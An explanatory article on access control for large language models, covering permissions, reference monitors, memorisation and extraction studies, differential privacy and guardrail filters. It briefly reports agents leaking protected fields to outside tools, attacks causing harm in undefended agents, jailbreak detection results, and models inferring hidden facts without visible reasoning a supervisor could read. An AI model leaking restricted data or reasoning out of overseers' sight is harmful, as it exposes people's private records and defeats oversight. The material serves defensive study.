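# Access control inside large language models: guardrails, separate models and permissions by purpose

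## What is access control, and where does a language model hold information?

Access control is the part of computer security that decides who may use each resource and enforces that decision. It lets a bank customer open her own account online but nobody else's, and it can show two colleagues different folders on the same office drive. Engineers worked out most of the main ideas in the 1960s and 1970s, when many people first began to share one computer.

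Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have renewed interest in access control. An organisation may train a model on its own files, or connect the model to them, and let all its staff question it, even though those staff rarely have the right to see the same files. A model has no built-in way to limit each person to the information they are allowed to see. Researchers and companies have proposed many ways to add one, from filters around the model to data stores kept outside it.

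### Subjects, resources and permissions

Security engineers call the person or program requesting access the *subject*, and the thing requested, such as a file or a device, the *resource* (or "object" in older texts). One definition of *access control* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is "the decision to permit or deny a subject access to system objects". A *permission* is one particular form of access, so permission to read a file is separate from permission to change it.

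Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, uses an airline as an example. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for her flights. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the protection mechanism as a wall around each resource, with one door and a guard. The guard must know who may enter and have a reliable way to identify whoever is at the door. Checking identity, for instance with a password, is called *authentication*, and every form of access control depends on it.

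Now take a hospital that gives its staff an assistant built on a language model. The hospital holds a treatment guideline, data from a clinical trial, patient notes and invoices. Three people use the assistant, and the hospital wants them to have the following access:

| | Treatment guideline | Trial data | Patient notes | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | read | read | read | no access |
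| Researcher | read | read | no access | no access |
| Billing clerk | read | no access | no access | read |

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a similar example, in which a clinician who asks for a medical summary should get it but an office clerk who asks the same question should not.

A grid like this, with subjects down the side and resources along the top, is the standard way to picture permissions. Filling it in cell by cell would be impractical for a large organisation. One way to store the grid is by column, giving each resource an *access control list* (ACL) that names everyone who may use it. The list for the patient notes would name the hospital's doctors.

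Lists of names go out of date quickly. *Role-based access control* therefore gives permissions to roles, such as doctor or billing clerk, and people get permissions only through their roles. According to NIST, this helps because users and permissions are numerous and may change rapidly, whereas an organisation's roles are fairly stable. When a clerk moves to the research department, an administrator changes the clerk's role assignment and doesn't have to edit the permissions on each document. In 1995, NIST's *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control* described the approach as still largely at the stage of demonstrations and prototypes. It became a US national standard in 2004.

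A role may also be too broad a condition for access. In 2008, a critic of the standard objected that a doctor who opens a patient's chart should be that patient's attending doctor, which is a fact about two people rather than a job. NIST replied that the original 1992 model grants access "only if" the person holds the role, so holding the role doesn't guarantee access. Designers can add further conditions, which could include the purpose for which someone wants the information.

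Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles matter especially here. The first, *least privilege*, is that every user and every program should have only the permissions the job requires, which limits the damage from an error. The second is that the default should be no access. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice, because a faulty rule that grants access tends to shut out somebody who should get in, and that person complains, whereas a faulty rule that excludes people tends to let somebody in without anyone noticing in normal use.

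### The reference monitor

Correct permissions are of little use if people can get round them. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported on how that might be done. His panel took the hard case, a user with a legitimate account who writes programs in order to reach files he may not see. Its answer was the *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by any program to reach any data, device or other program. Anderson made three demands of it:

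- Nobody can tamper with it. If a user can alter the checker, its decisions are worthless.
- It checks every access. If designers exempt some group of programs, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standard.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson then assessed an existing operating system, GCOS III, against this standard. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, including when it handled input and output for a user. The operating system itself couldn't serve as the monitor because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, and nobody could verify that much code.

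He was equally blunt that a failed attack would not show that a system was secure. Teams of friendly attackers had, in any case, succeeded against every system they were known to have tried. A reference monitor is meant to provide stronger assurance by letting people examine the checking mechanism itself and check that nothing can bypass it.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, still contains the three demands almost word for word. None of the catalogue's standard baselines includes them, not even the one for high-impact systems, so they are more an ideal than common practice.

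### The same query, three different answers

A database makes the check easy to see. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, lets an administrator attach a rule to a table that determines which rows each user can read, and PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* sets out how. Suppose the hospital keeps all its documents in one table, with a column named `kind` that records what sort of document each row holds. The administrator could write:

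```
ALTER TABLE documents ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY doctor_reads ON documents
  FOR SELECT TO doctor
  USING (kind IN ('guideline', 'trial data', 'patient note'));

CREATE POLICY researcher_reads ON documents
  FOR SELECT TO researcher
  USING (kind IN ('guideline', 'trial data'));

CREATE POLICY clerk_reads ON documents
  FOR SELECT TO billing_clerk
  USING (kind IN ('guideline', 'invoice'));
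```

All three people, once they have ordinary permission to query the table, can now type the same request, for example for every document that mentions the blood thinner warfarin:

```
SELECT title FROM documents WHERE body LIKE '%warfarin%';
```

The doctor gets guidelines, trial records and patient notes, while the clerk gets guidelines and invoices, with no sign that anything is missing. This is because the database tests each row against the policy before it applies any condition from the user's query, and it does not process rows that fail. A narrow exception lets functions that cannot leak information run before the policy check. If the clerk asks only *how many* documents mention warfarin, the count excludes the patient notes. If the administrator switches row security on but forgets to write a policy, ordinary users see no rows, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's safe default.

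Even this system has gaps, which the manual lists. Superusers always bypass the policies, and a table's owner normally does. Checks that a value is unique also ignore them, so a clerk with permission to add records might learn from an error message that a hidden record already uses a certain number. If an administrator lowers someone's access and edits a row at the same moment, a badly timed query can, under some settings, still return the new contents. These are specific faults with known remedies, and they don't change the basic arrangement, in which the data sit in separate rows, each row has a rule, and the software applies the rule before anything reaches the user.

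### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its *weights*, often billions of numbers, determine how it turns text into a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. To write an answer, the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write this as π<sub>θ</sub>(*Y* | *X*), the probability of output *Y* given input *X*, where θ stands for the weights. The input contains the user's question, any accompanying documents and the available tools. Information can therefore reach an answer from the weights, from the input text or through a tool, and Li and colleagues test their method separately on each.

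**The weights.** Developers first *pretrain* a model by adjusting its weights on an enormous body of text until it predicts the next fragment well. What the model learns this way is its *parametric knowledge*. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of data and can change the model considerably. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, answered 28% of the questions correctly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on data from that test, it answered about 62% correctly. If the hospital fine-tunes a model on its patient notes, some of their contents pass into the weights, where there are no rows to attach a policy to.

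Some models have parts that an operator can separate. An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that developers train on particular data while the main model stays fixed. They can later attach or remove it. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and a small router that sends each fragment of text through only a few of them. In an ordinary model of this type, the division of labour emerges in training and, despite the name, nobody assigns the experts their subjects.

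**The input.** A model can also use any text it receives with the question, such as the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation or a document the user pastes in. In *retrieval*, software automatically searches a collection of documents for the passages most relevant to the question and adds them to the input. The weights do not change, and the model can use a passage only while it remains in the input.

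**Tools.** The surrounding software may let a model call other programs. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the software runs it, and the result goes back into the input. A diagram by Vassilev, in a NIST presentation on company chatbots, shows a model connected to documents, databases and the web, and to applications that write emails or perform calculations. Tools can take actions as well as read data, and each runs under some account. If the hospital's assistant queries the records database under an account that can read everything, the row policies apply to that account, so they treat the doctor and the clerk the same.

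So if the clerk asks for a named patient's last diagnosis, the answer might come from weights that the hospital fine-tuned on the notes, a note that the retrieval software fetched, or a database query that the assistant ran.

It may also come from several places at once. Li and colleagues give a rule for this. Let *C<sub>u</sub>* be the set of permissions that the user holds, and let *C<sub>q</sub>*, *C<sub>e</sub>* and *C<sub>g</sub>* be the permissions that the question, the accompanying documents and the tools require. The model should answer only if

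*C<sub>q</sub>* ∪ *C<sub>e</sub>* ∪ *C<sub>g</sub>* ⊆ *C<sub>u</sub>*

The user needs every permission required for each piece of information the answer uses. Suppose the researcher asks whether the trial supports a higher dose for one particular patient. Answering requires the trial data, which she may read, and the patient's notes, which she may not, so the correct response is a refusal. An administrator can label documents and tools in advance, but a question is harder to label because a person or system has to work out from its wording which restricted knowledge an answer would use.

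As Klisura and colleagues point out, a model has no built-in notion of who is asking, so the user's permissions must also be supplied to it. In *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025), the system around the model checks the user's credentials, looks up what the user may see and attaches the result to each query, where the user cannot alter it. The paper also groups data into *security domains*, each a body of records that all require the same credentials. The hospital has four: guideline, trial data, patient notes and invoices.

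### Confidential data and dangerous capabilities

Operators want to restrict confidential data and dangerous capabilities. Confidential data, such as a patient's diagnosis or unpaid bill, belongs in a record that the hospital can identify. The harm comes from disclosure, and the same sentence can be proper for a doctor to read but not for a clerk. A dangerous capability, such as skill in making a pathogen more infectious or breaking into computer networks, is different because a model may have learned it from thousands of public texts. There may be no single document to restrict, and the harm comes from what someone could do with the model's help.

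Developers have mostly handled the two differently. *Permit* (2026) contrasts training a model on one set of safety norms for everybody with setting explicit rules about who may have what. A model with only the shared norms refuses to help with a nerve agent, no matter who asks. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise contrasts restricting sensitive knowledge for everyone with releasing it to those who have permission.

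The distinction is not sharp, because much dangerous knowledge is *dual-use*, or useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. A company that wants to help a vaccine researcher work on a virus, but would rather not give an anonymous stranger the same help, has an access control problem much like the hospital's. Researchers therefore propose the same methods for both problems. Jayaraman and colleagues tested their adapters on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, and on WMDP, a set of questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In their experiments, knowledge relevant to weapons stands in for the records of a department that the user may not access.

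## Why can't a model be given permissions as a database is?

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes one model on all four of its security domains and wants the billing clerk to get from it only what she could read in the database. Several obstacles make it hard to apply database-style permissions to the model by labelling each weight with the domain it came from and switching off the weights she may not use. Some arise from how developers ordinarily train models, and a different design might remove them. Another predates language models and affects databases too.

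### Weights have no rows

In fine-tuning, the software takes a small batch of records, works out for each trainable weight which direction would make the correct next word more probable, and moves the weight slightly that way. In its simplest form, the result after *T* batches is

θ<sub>T</sub> = θ<sub>0</sub> − η(*g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub> + … + *g*<sub>T</sub>)

where θ<sub>0</sub> stands for the original weights, η sets the size of the steps, and *g<sub>t</sub>* is the direction in which the error on batch *t* grows fastest. Any batch can move any trainable weight, so a single weight ends up as the sum of thousands of small pushes from notes, invoices and guideline together. There is no one domain to write on its label. Nor can the hospital simply subtract the pushes that came from the notes, because each *g<sub>t</sub>* depends on the weights at that moment, and those already reflect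 every earlier batch. Jayaraman and colleagues trace the problem to this kind of training, which has no built-in means of keeping domains apart.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* makes the stronger claim that restricted knowledge is so entangled with general ability that a clean separation is nearly impossible without degrading the model. The evidence for this is mixed. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports that researchers can remove odd, artificial strings planted in the training data with little damage to the model, but that removing ordinary prose it has memorised tends to harm its general command of language. *Reason to Rote* (2025) offers a possible reason. In models that had memorised wrong answers to some reasoning problems, the parts of the network that produced those answers appeared to include all the parts that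 solved problems properly, so recall seemed to build on general reasoning.

By contrast, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that intervening on a small set of influential parameters stopped Pythia models from reciting memorised text. This may contradict the earlier evidence less than it seems to. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) identifies a circuit of only 141 connections, 0.43% of the model, that controls whether the model recites a passage, and suggests that such a small trigger may retrieve information stored across the whole network. If so, disabling the trigger would stop the recital but leave the information in the model.

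So entanglement results from ordinary training and isn't inevitable. Some researchers try to remove knowledge after training ("unlearning"), and others train the model to keep knowledge separate from the start. But the hospital can't take a model trained in the usual way and sort its weights by the information they store.

### An answer doesn't show where it came from

If the hospital checked each answer instead of changing the weights, the check would be harder than it is in a database. PostgreSQL identifies each row before returning it, so it can easily check the user's permission. A language model returns words with no record of the training data that made them probable. If the clerk reads in an answer that patients on warfarin need a blood test before surgery, the same wording could derive from the guideline, which she is allowed to read, or from several hundred patient notes that are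 closed to her.

*Position*, a Microsoft paper by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), objects that data-loss-prevention tools, which scan text for things like financial data and health information, may recognise a diagnosis but cannot detect whether an answer derives from training data that the user has no right to see.

A search for copied passages would also miss many disclosures. Bhatt and colleagues stress that a model can reveal restricted material by paraphrasing it or generalising from it. Their example is an employee outside the personnel department who questions a model that the company fine-tuned on its pay policies. In the hospital, a model trained on the notes might tell the clerk that one surgeon usually postpones operations on diabetic patients. It could do this even if no single note says so, because fine-tuning is meant to teach a model patterns that run across many documents.

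Training a model on one subject can also change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave in general as though it were living in the nineteenth century. An administrator who blocked questions about birds would not have contained the change.

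### How much do fine-tuned models reveal?

How much this matters in practice depends on how much restricted information models reveal. Recent measurements range from almost none to almost all, varying with the set-up.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times, among 75,000 other fine-tuning examples. They fine-tuned four small models and tested whether someone who knew the text around a contact detail, but not the detail itself, could extract it. The success rate on Llama 3.2 1B was 16% for details that appeared five times, 64% at ten and 95% at twenty. On Gemma 3 1B, it was almost zero at ten repetitions and 62% at fifty. They also trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 details at several frequencies to make sure that repetition was the cause. None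 could be extracted after one appearance, but 36% could after five and 98% after fifty.

The training task included picking out personal details and repeating them, which probably made leaks more likely. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the hospital's in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge reports from a Munich hospital to draft follow-up plans. Personal names appeared in the reports but never in the text the models were learning to write. Fine-tuning still made the models more confident about the names. With a small hint, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters produced the right name in the right place 91 times, up from 25 before fine-tuning, although the number of distinct names stayed at 15. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the count fell from 83 to 48. Without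 the hint, the count never exceeded 13 for any Llama model.

Szep and colleagues also report much larger counts, in the thousands, for output that matched any name anywhere in the records. The small Llama model scored 9,638 on that measure before fine-tuning and 11,754 after it, so many of the matches are presumably common names that the model produced by chance.

Repetition had a very large effect in Noor and colleagues' study, but in the Munich data it explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced a name. This may be because the planted details recurred in a fixed context, while the names recurred in varied ones. Either way, an administrator can't assume a record is safe just because it appears only a few times.

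*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) is more reassuring, reporting that models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small add-on adapters, were highly resistant to extraction even when success was defined generously. But Noor and colleagues also used LoRA. What the attacker already knows may explain the difference, and a colleague inside the hospital is likely to know a lot.

None of these tests can show that a model holds nothing else. Chatbots don't usually reproduce text from their training under standard tests, but *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how further fine-tuning on new data led ChatGPT to reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. Anderson similarly argued in 1972 that a failed attack on an operating system is weak evidence that the system is secure.

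A model can reveal that a record was in its training data without revealing the record's contents. *Membership inference* is a test that judges from a model's behaviour whether given text was in its training data. In a wider set of runs by Noor and colleagues, such a test scored above 0.96 on several models trained without privacy protection, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the main runs, the same test scored only 0.54 at identifying which details the models would output. That is reassuring for a contact list, but if the training set is the records of an addiction clinic, confirming that somebody's file is in it reveals the main secret, that the person was a patient there.

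### Permitted facts that add up to a forbidden one

Even a perfect check on every record would leave a problem that database researchers have known about for decades. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), call it the *inference problem*. In their example, an engineering department has only one female professor. If the university publishes the total salary of all the department's professors and the total for the men, anyone can find her salary by subtracting the second total from the first, even though each total looks harmless on its own.

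*NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 guide by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, distinguishes inference from aggregation. Inference means that users deduce restricted information from what they are allowed to see. Aggregation means that a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. For example, a list of employees and a list of salaries may each be open, while the pairing of names with salaries is confidential. In both cases, the leak comes from what the information means, and nobody breaks through a security mechanism.

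As a partial remedy, database designers can refuse queries about very small groups, and about very large ones, since subtracting a large group from the whole leaves a small one. They can also add noise to the results or log the statistics already released. Many researchers made the problem manageable by assuming that people draw inferences only from what is in the database. Ashby and colleagues warn that real adversaries also use common knowledge, common sense and expertise in the field. A pretrained language model already has extensive background knowledge and can draw inferences itself.

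*Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports a test of whether a model would infer a dangerous fact if a developer deleted every statement of it from the training data but left hints scattered through other documents. As a harmless stand-in, the researchers took five well-known cities, including Paris, and gave each a meaningless label such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, giving its distance and direction from known places at least 2,000 kilometres away. The statements never named the city, and no single statement was enough to identify it. When asked what City 50337 was, the fine-tuned models gave the correct name 56% of the time on average. When asked to pick out a typical local food from those of neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

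The models did this without writing out any reasoning, so a supervisor would have had nothing to read. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements into the model's input instead of training it on them, the model essentially failed, which suggests that the inference took place during training.

Thousands of tidy statements about one hidden fact are very different from a real archive, and the ability was unreliable, especially for complicated patterns. The researchers thought the models of the time were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and both models are now old.

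A more recent experiment removed a skill rather than a fact. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which nobody is ever in check. When a new game did contain a check, the models' top-ranked legal reply matched the player's move 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for models trained on all games. However, a related model, which was not trained to predict replies to check, learned which replies were good without properly learning that it had to make one. It put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

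Even if the hospital sets the correct permission on every document, those permissions don't determine what a user can learn from a model trained on several of them. The problem is harder with *agents*, models that carry out tasks by calling tools. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may discover documents as it works, so nobody can list the combinations of documents in advance. The paper calls the problem unsolved in the general case.

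### Non-interference

Security researchers have an exact standard for "the clerk learns nothing from the notes". *Non-interference* is the property that data a person may not see has no effect on anything that person observes. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, adapted it to models. Let *a* be the set of security domains that a user may access, and let *D* and *D′* be any two training sets that are identical in those domains and may differ in all the others. Write *M<sub>D</sub>*(*a*, *x*) for the probabilities that a model trained on *D* gives to every possible answer when this user asks *x*. The model satisfies non-interference for her if, for every question,

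*M<sub>D</sub>*(*a*, *x*) = *M<sub>D′</sub>*(*a*, *x*)

If the hospital rewrote all the patient notes, retrained the model and gave it to the clerk, she should not be able to tell. Even the point where an answer ends must not depend on the notes.

Ordinary fine-tuning on mixed data fails this test. Suppose a very simple model learns only how often each word follows a phrase, and its training data contain 100 sentences that begin "The patient received". Eighty are in the guideline and the trial data, and 20 of those continue with "warfarin". The other 20 are in the patient notes, and 15 of those continue with "warfarin". The model therefore gives "warfarin" a probability of 35%, whoever asks. If the notes had never mentioned the drug, the probability would be 20%. The researcher is allowed to read the guideline and the trial data but not the notes, yet the notes have changed what she sees.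 A real model has billions of weights instead of one frequency table, but its probabilities also depend on all the data it was trained on.

Nobody's diagnosis has leaked in this example, so it is fair to ask whether such a strict standard is worth having. It is useful because, if the notes never touch any part of the model that serves the researcher, an engineer can establish that from the design without guessing what attackers will try. Anderson wanted much the same for the reference monitor. PostgreSQL's row policies nearly meet the standard, but fall short in small, known ways. For example, interference occurs when a clerk tries to add a record and an error reveals that a hidden record already uses the same number.

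Non-interference does not solve the inference problem, because it concerns only the effect of forbidden data, and the City 50337 experiment used no forbidden data. If the permitted documents together imply a secret, a model trained only on those documents may work out the secret and state it, and the equation above still holds.

### Differential privacy

A weaker guarantee would let restricted data have some influence but put a limit on it. *Differential privacy* does this for single records. A randomised training method *A* is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *O* of possible results,

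P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *O*) ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × P(*A*(*D′*) ∈ *O*)

The presence of one record can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>. At ε = 0.1 that is a factor of about 1.1, at ε = 1 about 2.7, and at ε = 5 about 148. (Developers of language models mostly use a slightly looser version, which adds a tiny constant δ to the right-hand side.)

The usual method for neural networks limits the size of each example's effect on the weights during fine-tuning, then adds random noise so that the remaining effect of any one example is hard to tell from chance. Noor and colleagues found that the limit alone was not enough. Llama still leaked every detail that appeared fifty times, and Gemma 3 leaked more with the limit (83%) than without it (62%). With noise added at ε = 5, none of 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded.

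The protection reduced accuracy. The table shows scores on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

| Model | Repetitions at which at least half the details came out, ordinary training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy with differential privacy (ε = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
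| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | not reached by 50 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Szep and colleagues got similar results with the Munich discharge reports. Differential privacy cut the number of matching names by over 60%, more than any other method they tried, but training was unstable and the results varied considerably between runs.

The formal guarantee covers one record, and a secret often sits in many. Suppose 50 notes concern the same patient. To compare a model trained with them to one trained without them, change the data one note at a time. Each change can multiply a probability by up to *e*<sup>ε</sup>, so *k* changes can multiply it by

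*e*<sup>ε</sup> × *e*<sup>ε</sup> × … × *e*<sup>ε</sup> = *e*<sup>*k*ε</sup>

With ε = 1 and *k* = 50, the permitted factor is *e*<sup>50</sup>, about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. An answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance without the notes could become nearly certain with them, even though the training still satisfied its guarantee. To keep the factor for the whole group at *e*, the hospital would need ε = 0.02 per note, which requires far more noise.

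An organisation's records are usually related. Doctors copy text from one letter to the next, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that models can memorise text by piecing it together from passages that only partly overlap. A security domain is larger than a group of related records. Tiwari and colleagues built domains from an archive of online discussions, and each held between 3,000 and 900,000 samples.

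The arithmetic gives only a worst case, though. In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, a detail repeated 50 times at ε = 5 had a theoretical limit of *e*<sup>250</sup>, a number with 109 digits, so the theorem guaranteed effectively no protection, yet no such detail leaked. The hospital might reasonably find that reassuring, but it would be relying on the failure of the attacks that three researchers happened to try rather than on the theorem.

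### Is bounded leakage enough?

Bhatt and colleagues argue that access control for organisations has to be deterministic, so the system must either establish that a user may have the information or withhold it. They consider alternatives, including cleaning the training data, filtering output and differential privacy, and conclude that each may make a leak less likely but none reliably rules one out. Differential privacy allows some leakage by definition. They argue that developers often have to choose a large ε, which weakens the privacy guarantee, to keep the model useful, and that protecting whole groups of records would ruin the model. They would have an organisation give a fine-tuned model only to people who may read everything in its training data. Jayaraman and colleagues likewise call access control "absolute".

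Differential privacy is also unsuited to access control, as Tiwari and colleagues observe, because it limits what everybody learns from the protected records. The doctor, who is entitled to read the patient notes, gets the same blurred version as the clerk.

Still, people accept less than certainty from access controls elsewhere. Denning and Schlorer describe a hospital database that gives administrators statistical summaries of records they may not open. By the time they wrote, census agencies had spent decades limiting what people could infer from published tables. Such controls were meant to keep both the risk and the loss of information acceptable at a reasonable cost, and nobody expected them to be perfect.

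Tiwari and colleagues built a system with strict non-interference, but they also describe a relaxed form called *ε-non-interference*. It would let forbidden domains change the probability of an answer by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>, with the limit applying to all those domains together instead of to each record. They expect it could improve answers to questions outside the user's own domains, but they leave designing such a system to future work. They also concede that differential privacy may be the better choice when there are millions of domains, such as one for each customer, and a separate part of the model for each would require too many resources.

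Differential privacy limits each record's influence on a model. This works when the overall pattern can be known and only individuals need protection, provided that few records concern the same person. The clerk, for example, might be allowed to know that a third of the hospital's patients take warfarin, but not which ones. Differential privacy offers little protection when the pattern itself needs protecting, because it preserves what many records have in common to keep the model useful. A company's plan to close a factory may run through fifty memos, none of which would reveal it alone. Similarly, a model may pick up a dangerous capability from thousands of texts, none of which it needed individually.

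## What can guardrails around a model hold back?

An organisation can try to limit what a model reveals by adding *guardrails*, which are rules, filters or second models that inspect the model's inputs or outputs. Guardrails don't change the model's weights, so an organisation can use them even with a model that it rents and cannot retrain.

### One request through the layers

Suppose the hospital has fine-tuned its assistant on all four security domains, and the billing clerk asks it, "Why did the surgeon postpone Anna Novak's operation?" She has a reason to ask, because the invoice shows two extra nights, but the answer is in the patient notes.

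The clerk has signed in with a password, so the software can attach her role to the request. An input filter checks her question before the model receives it. The filter might well stop a question about a named patient's treatment, but it would probably pass "Why does the Novak invoice include two extra nights?", even though both questions have the same truthful answer.

If the question passes, the software places it after the *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The operator could state there that the user is a billing clerk and must not receive clinical details. Nothing enforces this instruction because it is only more text in the input, although developers can train a model to refuse requests based on the user's role. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a test in which agents passed protected details to outside tools in 60 of 120 sessions, under policies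 of varying strictness. Sessions with a leak exposed, on average, more than three of the four protected fields. Stricter policies steadily reduced leaks from DeepSeek's models but not from Claude models, though the samples were too small to support firm conclusions about that difference.

After the model drafts an answer, an output filter examines it. This second check can catch content that the question gave no sign of. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a tool for web applications with faulty permission checks. In one test application, rule-based checks on the incoming request missed a leak that a language model caught by inspecting the response. A fixed rule applied to the response might have caught it too.

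Redaction software may then blank out names, dates of birth and account numbers and let the rest through. The clerk would read that the surgeon postponed "[name]'s" operation because of an infection, and she would know whose operation it was because she had asked about Anna Novak.

Finally, a log records the question, the answer and each filter's decision. Security staff can use it to find out who received what and to notice somebody who has tried forty wordings of one question, but it doesn't prevent the disclosure. The log contains restricted text, so it needs its own access control list.

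Like a reference monitor, this chain can check every message, but it checks words, whereas a reference monitor checks attempts to reach a resource. Anderson also required that a reference monitor be simple enough to analyse completely, and nobody can do that for a filter that is a neural network with billions of weights.

### What different filters can recognise

The simplest filters match patterns. *Data-loss prevention* tools rely heavily on them, looking for patterns such as sixteen digits arranged like a payment card number or the format of the hospital's patient numbers. An engineer can read such a rule and predict what it will do. Exact matching can also catch copied text. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a small pilot in which attacks on undefended agents caused harm in 7 of 14 runs. Tight confinement stopped all the harm but also blocked two of eight legitimate tasks.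 When the researchers allowed uploads through a checkpoint, the legitimate tasks worked again, but sensitive text got out in two runs. Checking for complete lines copied from the protected material stopped both leaks and kept all eight tasks working.

A check for copied lines still misses paraphrases. Bhatt and colleagues note that companies also want to protect strategic plans and internal policies, which have no standard format to search for.

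A *trained classifier* can handle new wording. Developers train a model, usually a small one, on labelled examples to score how well any text fits a category, such as clinical information. The operator chooses the threshold score at which the filter blocks a message. Lowering the threshold raises the filter's *recall*, the share of forbidden messages that it blocks, but also its *false-alarm rate*, the share of permitted messages that it blocks. Harmless questions on sensitive subjects are often blocked. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries, but also blocked 6.4% and 1.3% of benign clinical queries, respectively.

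The operator can instead use a general language model as a judge, giving it a written policy with each message and asking for a verdict. The operator can then add a rule by writing one more sentence. However, *SafePyramid* (2026) tested guard models that accept a custom policy and found them competitive only at the simplest level. Their performance collapsed when rules depended on one another or the policy used an unfamiliar framework. Hospital rules often depend on one another. For example, a clerk may see a diagnosis code if the insurer disputes the bill, unless the patient has objected.

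Judges are also slow. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) set a target of 100 milliseconds per verdict, which ruled out models served over the internet by OpenAI and Anthropic, and smaller, self-hosted models blocked much more legitimate traffic. Companies often combine fast and slow models. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what a slower reasoning model should assess, and sometimes runs that assessment in parallel so that the user doesn't have to wait, which means the user may get the answer before the verdict arrives.

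### An independent comparison

Most published scores for guard models come from the companies that make them. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 systems from 17 developers, and none of the three sells guardrails. They tested specialised guard models against general models acting as judges, on plainly harmful requests and on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards. These are four of their results:

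| System | Type | Task | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | specialised | harmful requests | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | general | harmful requests | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard | specialised | jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | general | jailbreaks | 86.4% | 12.5% |

On plain requests, the best specialised detector and the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, were about equally accurate, but the detector took 0.19 seconds and gpt-oss-120b took 0.72. On jailbreaks, the specialised detectors tended to react to a prompt's unusual form rather than to what it asked for, so they also blocked harmless questions written in the same form. Newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms but rarely caught more attacks.

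The 0.0% comes from a test of plain requests with only 300 benign prompts, all chosen to be clearly harmless. A filter that wrongly stops 1% of such prompts would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of stopping none of the 300. Real traffic also contains borderline questions, which the test left out.

Test data can inflate a model's score in less obvious ways. In the first run, a small Mistral model scored highest, at about 97%, but Waibl and colleagues doubted the result because another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. After they had a different model paraphrase those prompts, the score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

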